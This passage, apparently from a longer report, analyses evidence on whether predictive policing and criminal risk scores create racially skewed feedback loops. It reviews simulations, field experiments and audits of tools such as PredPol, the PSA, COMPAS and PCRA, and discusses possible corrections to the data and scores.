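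That result shows skewed records leading to skewed patrols, but not the reverse. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. Predicted crime in the targeted areas then rose further and further above predicted crime elsewhere. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the test shows how the algorithm responds to extra discoveries but not how many discoveries real patrols would make.

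PredPol objected to the study, telling Mic in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison, and that any skewed records would cause the same problem. PredPol's objection is a good reason not to treat the Oakland figures as a description of its product in use. In making it, the company also concedes the study's main premise, that drug records partly reflect police choices.

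A simulation of Baltimore found that a feedback loop can favor either race. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with two simpler maps of crime density, one using the past month's records and the other a year's. The study simulated 300 days of patrols starting in January 2019. Each officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime in the same neighborhood. The simulation was run in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether residents also reported 40 percent of crimes.

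PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest average gap between patrols in Black and white neighborhoods. But under PredPol, patrols became more uneven across neighborhoods in all eight settings, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the one-year map. A department that tested the systems for only a few weeks could therefore choose the one whose patrols become unequal fastest.

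When the researchers used only data on aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods over time. When they used data on all recorded crimes, patrols shifted toward white neighborhoods in most settings. In some cases the racial gap narrowed for a while because patrols started out concentrated in one group's neighborhoods and moved toward the other's.

The Baltimore simulation treated recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes that happened and gave every neighborhood the same reporting rate. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) examined what happens when reporting rates differ. They generated artificial crime data for Bogotá, Colombia, and removed the crimes that victims in each district would probably not have reported. Two prediction methods then placed too few hot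 spots in districts where victims report less, regardless of how much crime those districts had.

Semsar and colleagues point out that the Bogotá study did not simulate patrols, so it too shows a one-way effect. The study still gives reason to doubt that victims' reports are neutral. If residents of a heavily policed area distrust the police and rarely call them, software that uses these reports could send too few patrols there for burglary, while officers looking for drugs make too many arrests.

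### The Los Angeles experiment

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the others, but officers didn't know which method had been used. Both methods aimed to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

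The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division stayed the same or fell slightly on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on those days, but the algorithm had picked places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent on analyst days.

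This is the strongest field evidence about arrests under predictive policing, and it counts against the idea that the algorithm made police more biased than they already were. But several features of the experiment limit what it can say about a loop:

- It compared the algorithm with human analysts, not with patrols that ignored past crime. If both methods sent police to the same group's neighborhoods, the comparison would show no difference.
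- The method of choosing boxes changed from day to day within the same division, so the experiment could not detect a gap that builds up over months of using one method.
- The researchers had data on arrests but not on stops and searches that ended without one.
- The algorithm used reports of property crime, for which the urn model predicts only a weak loop.

Brantingham and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased under both methods, and that there may be reason for pessimism if software uses arrests or discretionary offences instead. Two of the three researchers were founders and directors of PredPol.

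Later evidence from other cities leaves the link between predictions and arrests uncertain. Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino Neighborhoods* (2021) examined 5.9 million predictions that PredPol made for 38 US jurisdictions. In 32 of them, the most-targeted areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. Eleven departments supplied arrest data, and arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. Almost every department refused to say how officers had responded, so it is unclear whether officers ignored the predictions or patrolled the areas without making more arrests.

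### When conduct responds to policing

The simulations above hold crime fixed, but police presence can change it. In the Los Angeles experiment, crime fell by 7.4 percent at average patrol levels when officers used the algorithm's boxes. If patrols prevent crime, the targeted area produces fewer records, which weakens the loop. But Gizmodo cites a 2019 study in which boys police stopped more often reported more delinquency over the next 18 months. If stops contribute to offending, the loop would create real differences in conduct between groups that began the same.

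In theory, false positives can also affect how people behave. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models people who compare their chance of punishment if they commit a crime with their chance if they don't. Punishing innocent people narrows that difference, which gives everyone in the group less reason to obey the law. The paper proves that, under the model's assumptions, the rule that minimises crime has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups. The model concerns verdicts on past acts, so it applies only loosely to predictions, but it suggests that a gap in false positive rates could cause harm beyond the people wrongly flagged.

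### From a high score to closer supervision

Some police departments have used predictions about individuals to decide whom to visit. Lum and Isaac describe a police commander in Chicago who visited a 22-year-old man to warn him against committing crimes. The man had no violent record, but he was one of about 400 people on a "heat list" that drew on arrest data. In Pasco County, Florida, sheriff's deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people whom the office's tools had forecast to commit crimes, Gizmodo reports. At least one in ten of those people was a minor.

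About 1 in 69 American adults was on probation or parole at the end of 2021, according to Brinkman, Jordan and Neal. People under supervision must follow rules such as keeping appointments and paying fees, and breaking one is a "technical violation" even if it is not a crime. Agencies often supervise people with high scores more closely, which gives officers more chances to notice violations. If an agency or court counts those violations in the next assessment, the score rises again.

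Suppose two people each break a rule six times a year. One is under ordinary supervision, where an officer notices 10 percent of violations, and the other is under close supervision, where an officer notices 30 percent. The chance of at least one recorded violation in a year is then 47 percent for the first person and 88 percent for the second.

Hyatt and Barnes tested this link in a randomised trial in Philadelphia. They assigned high-risk probationers to intensive or standard supervision and followed them for a year. The two groups had similar rates of new offending, but those under intensive supervision had more technical violations and were more likely to go to jail. Because assignment was random, the difference came from the supervision. Some of the extra violations may have come from having more appointments to miss, as well as from closer monitoring.

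A parole reform provides evidence from the opposite direction. Brinkman and colleagues found that returns to prison for technical violations then fell sharply, while returns for new crimes did not change. Court records from Cook County, Illinois, also showed no sign of more crime among parolees. The number of recorded failures therefore depended heavily on how the state supervised people.

However, technical violations carry some information about future crime. Rose (2021), in *Who Gets a Second Chance?*, studied a 2011 reform in North Carolina that reduced prison punishments for technical violations of probation. About 40 percent of rule breakers would go on to commit crimes if spared harsh punishment. Violations were significantly more common among Black probationers, and the reform closed a 33 percent racial gap in incarceration without substantially widening the gap in reoffending. Rose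 concludes that the rules identify riskier people overall but disproportionately affect low-risk Black offenders. Violations therefore resemble the mixed case in the worked example, where some extra records are informative and others are noise.

### Whether prison continues the loop

A high score can also contribute to a prison sentence, but studies disagree about how prison affects reoffending. Rose and Shem-Tov (2021), in *How Does Incarceration Affect Reoffending?*, compared people in North Carolina just above and below the points where sentencing guidelines become stricter. A year in prison reduced the chance of another prison term by 44 percent within three years of sentencing and 21 percent within eight. Part of the early reduction may be due to people being locked up for some of that time.

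In Michigan, Harding and colleagues compared people whose sentences differed because they happened to get different judges. A prison sentence raised the chance of later imprisonment by 18 to 19 percentage points, mostly through technical violations rather than new felonies. The contrast suggests that whether prison raises or lowers the chance of later imprisonment depends partly on how strictly a state supervises people after release.

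The PSA adds points for an earlier sentence to incarceration, so prison can raise a person's score even when it makes them less likely to reoffend.

### What a single audit can miss

Most audits score people once and check for rearrests a year or two later. In *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, Laufer (2020) argues that these audits miss effects that build up when courts and agencies assess the same person repeatedly. Laufer models each person as an urn that starts with one ball for "high risk" and one for "low risk". Each assessment draws a ball to set the person's label, then more balls of that kind are added to the urn.

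Suppose each person's risk label is drawn from an urn that starts with one high-risk ball and one low-risk ball, so everyone has a 50 percent chance of a high-risk label. Each assessment then adds balls that match the label drawn. If it adds one ball, a first high-risk label raises the chance of another to 67 percent, and a second raises it to 75 percent. If it adds ten balls, the first high-risk label alone raises the chance to 92 percent, and most people end up with nearly all high-risk or nearly all low-risk labels, even though they began identical. If labels have little effect on later assessments, everyone stays close to 50 percent.

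In a longer draft, *Beyond Validity* (2021), Laufer adds two groups. If one group starts with a higher average risk, the gap between them stays the same on average, as it does in the patrol model with equal crime rates. The gap grows if every assessment also adds a small bias. With a bias of one percentage point per assessment, Laufer's formula implies an average gap of about 10 points after ten assessments and 63 points after a hundred. A one-point bias would be hard to detect in an ordinary audit. Few people go through close to a hundred assessments, so the ten-assessment figure is more relevant.

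Laufer calls the urn results purely theoretical. The draft also uses Philadelphia court records from 2011 to compare people with similar PSA scores, criminal histories and current charges. Each extra day in a person's sentence was associated with 0.13 extra days of later prison sentences, counted until two years after the minimum term. Judges may have given longer sentences to people they had other reasons to think would reoffend, so the association does not establish that longer sentences caused the extra prison time later.

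A feedback loop can also make a score look more accurate without improving its predictions. In the worked example, an audit based on rearrests counted 34 percent of group A's flags as correct, because police caught only 40 percent of reoffenders. If each flag brings closer supervision, so that police catch 70 percent of the flagged reoffenders, the audit will count 60 percent of the flags as correct, even though the same people are flagged and commit the same offences.

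## How large the effect is in risk tools that have been studied

The most direct estimate comes from a simulation based on Texas court records, in which unequal detection widened the gap between Black and white people's average scores by 4 to 8 percent of each tool's range. A gap of that size could raise a false positive rate by about two to seven percentage points, depending on the cutoff.

### What an ideal measurement would need

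To measure the effect directly, researchers would need to know who reoffended without relying on arrests, so that they could count how many people who did not reoffend were flagged as high risk. They would also need to compare groups that behaved the same way in the past but were policed differently. Otherwise, one group might be flagged more often because its behavior was different.

For example, a team could score several thousand people from heavily and lightly policed neighborhoods, then interview them confidentially over the next two years about offences unknown to the police. The Florida study of Lyft drivers came close to this for speeding, because location data showed how fast each driver went, but it did not involve risk scores.

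Studies of real tools meet these needs only in part. The Texas simulation estimates past offences that police missed, but it does not track who later reoffends. The other studies follow people over time or compare their scores, but they rely only on official records.

### Simulated offences in Harris County

Zilka and colleagues used records from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012. The records identify individuals, so the researchers could piece together each person's history and calculate the scores that different tools would have given. For 10,000 people chosen at random, they calculated four scores: the PSA's scales for new arrests and new violent arrests, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), and the third version of the British tool OGRS.

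The researchers first compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The gaps in average scores were small, between 0.5 and 2.8 percent of the score range. But they were almost bound to be small, because the tools rely largely on the same arrest records that the researchers used to match people. In the worked example, people with equal numbers of arrests have equal scores by definition, however unequal the policing. Yet among people who have committed four offences, those in group A average one arrest and those in group B average two.

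To make the second kind of comparison, the researchers had to estimate how many offences had not led to an arrest. They used the formula

offences = arrests / arrest rate

The arrest rates for drug offences and drunk driving came from the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, and those for violent and property crime from the National Crime Victimization Survey, separately by race, sex and age. Suppose police made 100 drug arrests in each of two groups and, based on the surveys, 5 percent of drug offences lead to an arrest in the first group and 10 percent in the second. The first group must then have committed 2,000 offences, 1,900 of which did not lead to an arrest, and the second group 1,000, 900 of which did not.

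The researchers assigned these extra offences to individuals at random, with a higher chance for people who had more arrests for the same type of offence. They then matched people again, this time on arrests and simulated offences combined. The table shows how much higher Black people's average scores were, as a percentage of each tool's score range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on simulated offences | Increase |
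|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| OGRS, version 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 | 8.0 |

The PSA's new-arrest score runs from 1 to 6, so a gap of 7.1 percent of that five-point range is about 0.36 points. This is as if 36 of every 100 Black people scored one point higher than white people with the same simulated history, and the rest scored the same. When the researchers matched people on arrests, the gap was only 0.06 points. The gap in OGRS, which estimates the probability of reconviction, is about 4 percentage points.

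### From a score gap to a false positive rate

The study does not report false positive rates, because it has no data on who later reoffended. A score gap changes the false positive rate more when more people score just below the cutoff.

Suppose 20 percent of white non-reoffenders are flagged and another 20 percent score one level below the cutoff. If 36 percent of Black non-reoffenders score one level higher than they would have as white people with the same history, about 7 percent of all Black non-reoffenders (36 percent of 20 percent) move across the cutoff, and their false positive rate rises from 20 to about 27 percent. At a stricter cutoff, with 3 percent flagged and 6 percent one level below, the rate rises from 3 to about 5 percent. As in the worked example, the stricter cutoff gives a smaller difference between the two groups' rates but a larger ratio.

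These figures are based on the assumption that the average gap also applies to people who will not reoffend. Those people have usually committed fewer offences, so police have had fewer chances to treat them differently, and their gap may be smaller.

### How firm the Texas estimate is

Zilka and colleagues had to make several choices that they could not settle with their data, including how much of the undetected crime to assign to people who already had an arrest record. In the figures above, all of it is assigned to them, which assumes that people without a record committed none. The researchers also tried 30, 50 and 80 percent, and varied how strongly past arrests predicted undetected offences. The size of the Black-white gap depended more on the tool than on these choices. The gap was slightly smaller when they estimated that share from data instead of fixing it.

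The researchers also tested what would happen if policing were more unequal than the national surveys suggest. Doubling Black people's arrest rates raised the gap on the PSA's new-arrest scale from 7.1 to 8.5 percent, and multiplying them by five raised it to 14.2 percent. The gap may grow slowly because, when arrest rates differ so much, fewer Black and white people have histories similar enough to match.

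The researchers did not test a smaller racial difference in arrest rates because they reasoned that it would not increase the harm. But the score gap could be much smaller than in the table in counties where the racial gap in marijuana detection shrinks or reverses once researchers measure public buying.

The effect was larger for men than for women, as the mechanism predicts, because racial differences in arrest rates are generally larger among men. Replacing arrests with simulated offences widened the gap on the PSA's new-arrest scale by 8.3 points for men under 30 and 7.1 points for men 30 or over. The gap widened by 3.8 points for women 30 or over and by 1.7 points for women under 30, though this last increase was smaller than its margin of error.

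The study found no clear effect on Hispanic people's scores. The gap between their scores and those of non-Hispanic white people stayed at or below about 1.2 percent of the range on every tool, and matching on simulated offences changed it by no more than 0.4 points. This is surprising, because the surveys show that Hispanic men are more likely than white men to be arrested for drug offences and drunk driving. But the NCVS included too few Hispanic offenders to estimate their arrest rates for other crimes, so the researchers used white people's rates. Hispanic ethnicity in the Texas database was also guessed from surnames, and the results changed considerably with the assumptions. The study is therefore weak evidence either way about Hispanic people.

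The VPRAI and OGRS results need particular caution. The Texas records lacked three of the VPRAI's nine items (outstanding warrants, length of residence and employment), and the researchers used past drug convictions to score its item for a history of drug abuse. In their version, a first drug conviction adds two points, one as a conviction and one as evidence of drug abuse, which may help explain why the VPRAI has the largest gap. The OGRS result comes from applying a British formula to American arrest patterns, so it cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect in England and Wales.

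The study applied national arrest rates to a single county, and its simulated offences are right only on average for each group. Some errors probably make the estimate too low. For example, victims do not report every crime, even in surveys, and the study used court records, which leave out arrests that did not lead to prosecution.

### False positives in COMPAS

Pollanen studied false positive rates using COMPAS scores for 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The Surveillance Ceiling theorem implies that if one group has more recorded risk factors on average than another, the ratio of their false positive rates should be larger than the ratio of their average factor counts.

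| | White defendants | Black defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of risk factors | 1.96 | 3.54 | 1.8 |
| False positive rate for violence | 4.9% | 14.2% | 2.9 |

The data fit the prediction, but Pollanen describes the comparison as an illustration that cannot show that policing is the cause. Real differences in offending would produce the same pattern. Suppose police in the worked example detected 25 percent of offences in both groups, but non-reoffenders in group B had committed an average of four past offences instead of two. They would still average one arrest, and their false positive rate would still be 5.6 times group A's, even though police treated the two groups alike.

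The increase is also smaller than a simple count of risk factors would produce. If the factors followed a Poisson distribution with the averages in the table, a cutoff of five would flag 4.9 percent of white defendants, which matches their actual false positive rate, and 28 percent of Black defendants, which is twice theirs. COMPAS is not a simple count, and people within each group vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. This comparison is a reason not to apply the very large ratios in Pollanen's theoretical examples to real tools.

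These false positives may also include people who reoffended but were not caught. Calculations that assume both groups reoffend at the same rate address that problem, but they also do not explain why Black defendants were flagged more often.

### The federal PCRA

*Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) makes the strongest empirical case that worries about racial bias in risk scores are exaggerated. It examines the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which US federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and which services to offer them. The PCRA has 15 items worth up to 18 points. Half of the points come from a criminal history section that also includes age, and the rest come from employment and education, social networks, substance abuse and attitudes.

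The researchers matched about 16,500 Black offenders with the same number of white offenders by age, sex and type of offence, then followed everyone for at least a year.

| | Black offenders | White offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 18) | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| New arrest for any offence | 31% | 24% |
| New arrest for violence | 9% | 6% |
| AUC for violent arrest | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Black and white offenders with the same score had almost the same chance of a new arrest. For violence, the score slightly overestimated white offenders' risk. Among people classed as moderate risk, police arrested 16 percent of Black offenders and 14 percent of white offenders for a new violent offence.

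Risk scores can match rearrest rates even when policing is unequal. In the worked example, if police caught 45 percent of reoffenders in group A and 60 percent in group B, they would rearrest 36 to 37 percent of people with three past arrests in each group. The score would appear to mean the same thing in both groups, but people with that score in group A would be more likely to reoffend.

However, that coincidence would probably not hold across a whole scale. With the same detection rates, police would rearrest 27 percent of people with two arrests in group A and 20 percent in group B. Among people with four arrests, they would rearrest 42 percent in group A and 49 percent in group B. Skeem and Lowenkamp found that arrest rates for the two groups they studied stayed close across the PCRA scale, which is some evidence against a large hidden effect.

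The result for violence is more informative, because the best national data suggest that police detect serious violence by Black and white offenders about equally. If drug enforcement had greatly inflated Black offenders' scores, those offenders should have had fewer new violent arrests than white offenders with the same score, but they had slightly more. Other differences between the groups could still have offset any inflation. For example, Black offenders may have returned to neighborhoods with more violence, a factor the PCRA does not measure.

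Skeem and Lowenkamp also address the objection that the PCRA merely uses biased records to predict biased arrests. They reply that criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well for both races, and that the sections on work, relationships, substance abuse and attitudes improved the predictions for both. They add that similar tools predict self-reported offenses. These findings show that the scores contain real information about behavior, but unequal policing could still have raised some people's scores.

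The second point is weaker if contact with police and courts also changes people's lives. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?* summarises a study of adolescents in which antisocial attitudes, behaviors and peers all increased after each arrest or conviction. So even items that do not mention arrests may partly reflect past enforcement. But attitudes, social networks and substance abuse contributed very little to the racial gap in PCRA scores, so enforcement's effect on them is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Its effect on work and education could matter more, since these accounted for 28 percent of the gap and a criminal record can make it harder to find a job.

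Criminal history accounted for 66 percent of the gap, or about 0.75 points on an 18-point scale. If policing had caused all of that difference, it would have raised Black offenders' average score by about 4 percent of the scale. Without matching on age, sex and offence, the gap was 1.9 points and criminal history accounted for 73 percent of it, so the equivalent increase would be about 7.5 percent. These figures are similar to the increases in the Texas simulation, but they depend on the assumption that policing caused every difference in records. The true effect could be larger only if Black offenders had committed less crime than white offenders before they were scored, or if policing also affected the other sections.

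The PCRA findings may not apply to other tools. Federal offenders differ from the people in state and local courts, and short risk scores that rely almost entirely on criminal records include little other information to offset an inflated record. The study also doesn't include false positive rates.

Validations of the PSA, PATTERN or OGRS have the same problem if they measure success by rearrest or reconviction. Pollanen reports that a re-validation of the PSA in Kentucky, funded by the PSA's developer, found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 for violence. Even if the AUCs were the same for Black and white defendants, they would not show how much policing had contributed to the scores.

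### People born a few years apart

Changes in policing over time allow a comparison that does not depend on race. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) studied 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They built models from data on people born from 1979 to 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. Arrests in Chicago had fallen steeply by the time the younger group reached early adulthood.

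The models were accurate for the older group but overestimated the younger group's chance of arrest. A model with a few standard risk factors, such as sex, self-control and family poverty, overestimated it by 89 percent. Younger people with a predicted chance of 40 percent had an actual chance of about 21 percent. A model with 35 pieces of information still overestimated by 56 percent. Adding whether a person had been arrested at 17 or 18 reduced the two models' overestimates to about 67 and 35 percent, respectively, for arrests at later ages.

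The error was large in every racial group. For the simpler model, it was about 67 percent for Black people, 104 percent for Latinos and 122 percent for white people and others. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* likewise found that differences in arrest between birth cohorts did not vary significantly by race or gender.

Policing accounts for only part of this error, because young people's behavior also changed. An earlier analysis of the same data, which Montana and colleagues cite, found that behavior and enforcement contributed about equally to the fall in arrests. If the two also contributed equally to the models' errors, the change in enforcement alone would have made the models overestimate by roughly 25 to 37 percent. This is a guess, because nobody has measured how much each contributed to the errors.

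The study shows that a score can become badly wrong when enforcement and behavior change after its developers collect their data. Lowering everyone's predicted risk would not fully fix it, because the old models also ranked people differently from new ones built from the younger group's own data. On average, only about 53 percent of the people in the highest-risk quarter were the same under both. Some tools go more than a decade without an update, such as one that New York City used from 2003 until 2020.

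Excluding drug arrests made almost no difference. In Chicago, all major types of arrest had fallen by at least two thirds, so the errors did not come only from changes in drug enforcement. *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (Sampson, 2026) restates the broader argument that people born only a few years apart have come of age under very different conditions of crime and crime control.

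The models in this study predicted both first contact with the criminal justice system and repeat arrests in a sample of the general population. Montana and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether the same errors appear among people who have already been arrested or convicted, the group that courts score.

### Estimates that hold criminal history fixed

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tried to isolate the effect of race on COMPAS scores by using several statistical methods to compare Black people with otherwise similar people of other races. They found that Black people's scores were 12 to 19 percent higher. If those percentages are relative to the average score in the data, which was 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 10, the gap is about 0.4 to 0.7 points.

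The article says that its "otherwise similar" comparison controls for criminal history. But policing affects scores mainly through criminal history, so holding that history fixed removes most of the effect of policing.

In the earlier PSA example, the man from group B gets the same score as any man from group A who has the same drug cases on record. An analyst who compared only people with the same record would therefore conclude that race had no effect on PSA scores, however unequal the policing was. In the PCRA study, criminal history accounted for 76 percent of the association between race and later violent arrest, so a comparison that held criminal history fixed would miss most of that association too.

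It is also unclear whether the COMPAS estimate holds criminal history fixed. The article's list of variables includes age, sex, marital status and custody status, but no measure of past arrests or convictions. If the analysis left out criminal history, the 12 to 19 percent includes the effect of every racial difference in criminal records, whether from policing or conduct.

The list does include each person's recommended level of supervision, which creates the opposite problem. People with the same recommended level probably already have similar scores, so comparing them would hide part of any racial gap. The estimate is therefore evidence of a racial difference in COMPAS scores, but it does not measure how much policing contributes to that difference.

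Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained a standard statistical model on the COMPAS data. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to be classified as high-risk in the original data, and 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. The researchers argue that optimizing a model for accuracy on a biased measure, such as rearrest, makes existing bias worse.

This result may have a simpler explanation. The model learned to reproduce COMPAS classifications, not to predict arrests, and a model that must choose between two labels can exaggerate differences. Suppose COMPAS rates 60 percent of one type of defendant and 40 percent of another as high risk. A model that always chooses the more likely label will rate everyone of the first type as high risk and no one of the second. This could widen a racial gap even if policing were equal.

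### Where the effect is likely to be large or small

The studies and the evidence on detection rates suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on what a score is meant to predict.

| Outcome | Racial gap in detection | Evidence from risk tools | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug arrest | Black rate more than twice the white rate for marijuana in most counties | No separate estimate in these studies | Large in many places |
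| Any arrest | Depends on the local mix of offences | Simulated gap grows by 6% of the range on the PSA | Moderate, but varies by place |
| Violent arrest | Small for serious violence nationally | Simulated gap grows by 4% of the range on the PSA; PCRA does not overestimate Black offenders' risk | Usually smaller, but depends on which records count |

Unequal drug enforcement affects both the records and the outcome, so an audit could miss a large gap in false positives. The gap should be smaller where police make few drug arrests, or where most of those arrests follow open sales that are equally visible in both groups.

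Most tools in these studies include a score for any new arrest, which combines offences that police detect very unequally with others that they detect about equally. The effect could be well above the Texas estimate in a county where drug possession and driving offences make up most of the court's work, and close to zero in one that rarely prosecutes them.

When a tool predicts violence, the outcome is more trustworthy than the records used to predict it. A drug case can add points toward the PSA's violence flag, and unproven booking charges could do the same in San Francisco. A violence score based only on convictions for serious violence would avoid much of this problem. In cities where police solve few assaults on Black victims, such a score could even understate the violent histories of Black offenders relative to those of white offenders elsewhere.

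## What changes to the data or the score can correct

Arrest data alone cannot show how much of a gap in false positive rates comes from policing and how much from conduct. Any correction meant to make scores reflect actual reoffending therefore needs outside evidence, or an assumption, about how many offences police miss in each group. Developers can change which records a score counts or which outcome it predicts, and courts can change how they use scores to flag people as high risk.

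### Dropping low-level arrests

The simplest correction is to leave out the records that depend most on police discretion. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2019) built a model for a large US metropolitan area that excluded juvenile arrests and past arrests for petty offences such as loitering. They kept adult arrests for offences that prosecutors would probably charge as felonies, many of which have an identifiable victim.

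Pennsylvania's sentencing commission replaced past arrests with convictions. According to *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019), it did so because what arrests predicted differed so much by race, and it accepted a less accurate model as a result. Using convictions is only a partial fix, because offences that police miss never reach court.

Dropping records also discards real evidence. Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, recalls that police there arrested Black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests were weak evidence of a Black man's risk. White men were rarely arrested, so three arrests were a warning sign. A score that ignores arrests loses that warning sign, and weighing arrests differently by race would keep it but raise legal problems.

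### Leaving out neighborhood

Adding information can make a score worse at predicting crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two people with the same arrest record, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. The one in the heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer offences, since police there catch a larger share of them. If neighborhood has little effect on conduct, that person is also less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests gives this person a higher score once it includes neighborhood, which makes it better at predicting arrest but worse at predicting crime.

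The researchers turn this into a small model, in which every quantity has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one:

offending = β × policing + other causes

arrests = α × policing + γ × offending + chance

Both equations apply in the past and in the future. A fourth number, δ, measures how far the other causes of offending persist over time. The researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and varied β, the link between neighborhood and conduct.

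When β is zero, their formulas imply that among people with the same past arrests, one standard deviation more policing is associated with 0.37 standard deviations more future arrests but 0.08 standard deviations fewer future offences. People with three arrests in the worked example show the same pattern.

The researchers derive from this a condition for leaving an item out of the score. A model trained on arrests predicts crime better without an item if, among people who are alike on the score's other items, that item is correlated with arrest in one direction and with crime in the other. The proof assumes that the item enters the model linearly and that accuracy is measured by average squared error.

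The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The paper's error formula implies that leaving the item out helps whenever its covariance with crime is less than half its covariance with arrest. With the settings above, this holds until β reaches about 0.38, so omitting neighborhood can help even when it is moderately linked to crime itself. By contrast, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that more information would not hurt if arrests differed from offending only by random error unrelated to the items in the score.

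They then tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model used age and number of past arrests. The complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests. The researchers trained both on real rearrests, but they had to simulate future offending. They gave each person this chance of a new offence:

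logit(chance) = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ × (high-policing district)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance outside a high-policing district is 43 percent. Inside one, it is 21 percent if ρ is −1 and 67 percent if ρ is 1. The complex model ranked people worse than the simple model when ρ was negative, and better only when ρ was clearly positive.

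The case study cannot show which value of ρ is right, because the offending was simulated. A district with many arrests may have more crime as well as more police, which would raise ρ. Stronger evidence that the problem occurs outside simulations comes from health care, where the researchers could check the true outcome. They trained models on data that imitated real records to predict patients' medical costs. A model that used 128 items found more patients with serious health needs than one that added past costs and demographic details, for a total of 150 items.

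Many criminal risk tools already leave out location. This avoids one distortion, but another remains because the number of past arrests still depends on how heavily police patrol.

### Predicting violent arrest

Developers can also replace "any arrest" with an outcome that police record more evenly. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent crime for this reason. Mayson agrees that scores should stop predicting any arrest, since the average arrest is for something too minor to justify detention. But she warns that "violence" is unclear, and could include burglary, a bar fight or drunk driving. Arrests for violent crime could also be skewed if, for example, white communities report less of their domestic violence.

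The main drawback is that violent arrests are rare. Pollanen gives the usual pretrial base rate as 2 to 5 percent for violent felonies, compared with 20 to 30 percent for any arrest. With a likelihood ratio of 4, a flag is correct 57 percent of the time at a base rate of 25 percent, but only 11 percent of the time at 3 percent. At the lower rate, a court would detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence. Pollanen proposes printing that figure next to the flag on the risk report.

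Pennsylvania's commission decided that it could not predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores. Mayson thinks this was right, and that an agency in that position should not switch to predicting a more common outcome just because it is easier.

Changing the outcome lets separate models for each group give past drug arrests the right weight, but it does not by itself correct the records used to predict that outcome.

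### Estimating the offences behind arrests

A measurement model treats offending as something that can't be observed directly and describes how it leads to arrests. To estimate the chance of reoffending, the simplest version divides the predicted chance of rearrest by the share of reoffenders whom police catch. In the worked example, people with three past arrests have a 32 percent chance of rearrest in group A and a 43 percent chance in group B. The table shows what an analyst would conclude under three assumptions about the share caught.

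| Assumed share of reoffenders rearrested | Estimated chance of reoffending, A | Estimated chance of reoffending, B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% in A, 70% in B (correct) | 81% | 61% |
| 50% in A, 60% in B | 65% | 71% |
| 55% in both | 59% | 78% |

Using the correct detection rates recovers the true risks. The second assumption correctly has police catching a larger share of reoffenders in group B, but it understates the gap, so group B's members still rank as riskier. To get the order right, the analyst must assume that the share caught in group B is at least 1.3 times as large as in the other group.

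In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) built a fuller version from the equations for policing, offending and arrests given above. In their Bayesian method, the analyst enters a range of plausible values for each unknown number, and the data narrow that range where they can. Arrest data cannot determine β or γ, so the researchers supplied narrow ranges centered on the true values.

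With that help, the model predicted simulated offending better than both the simple and the complex model at every value of β they tried. It did almost as well as a model trained on the offending itself. Its errors were also unrelated to the level of policing, whereas the other two models made systematic errors that depended on it.

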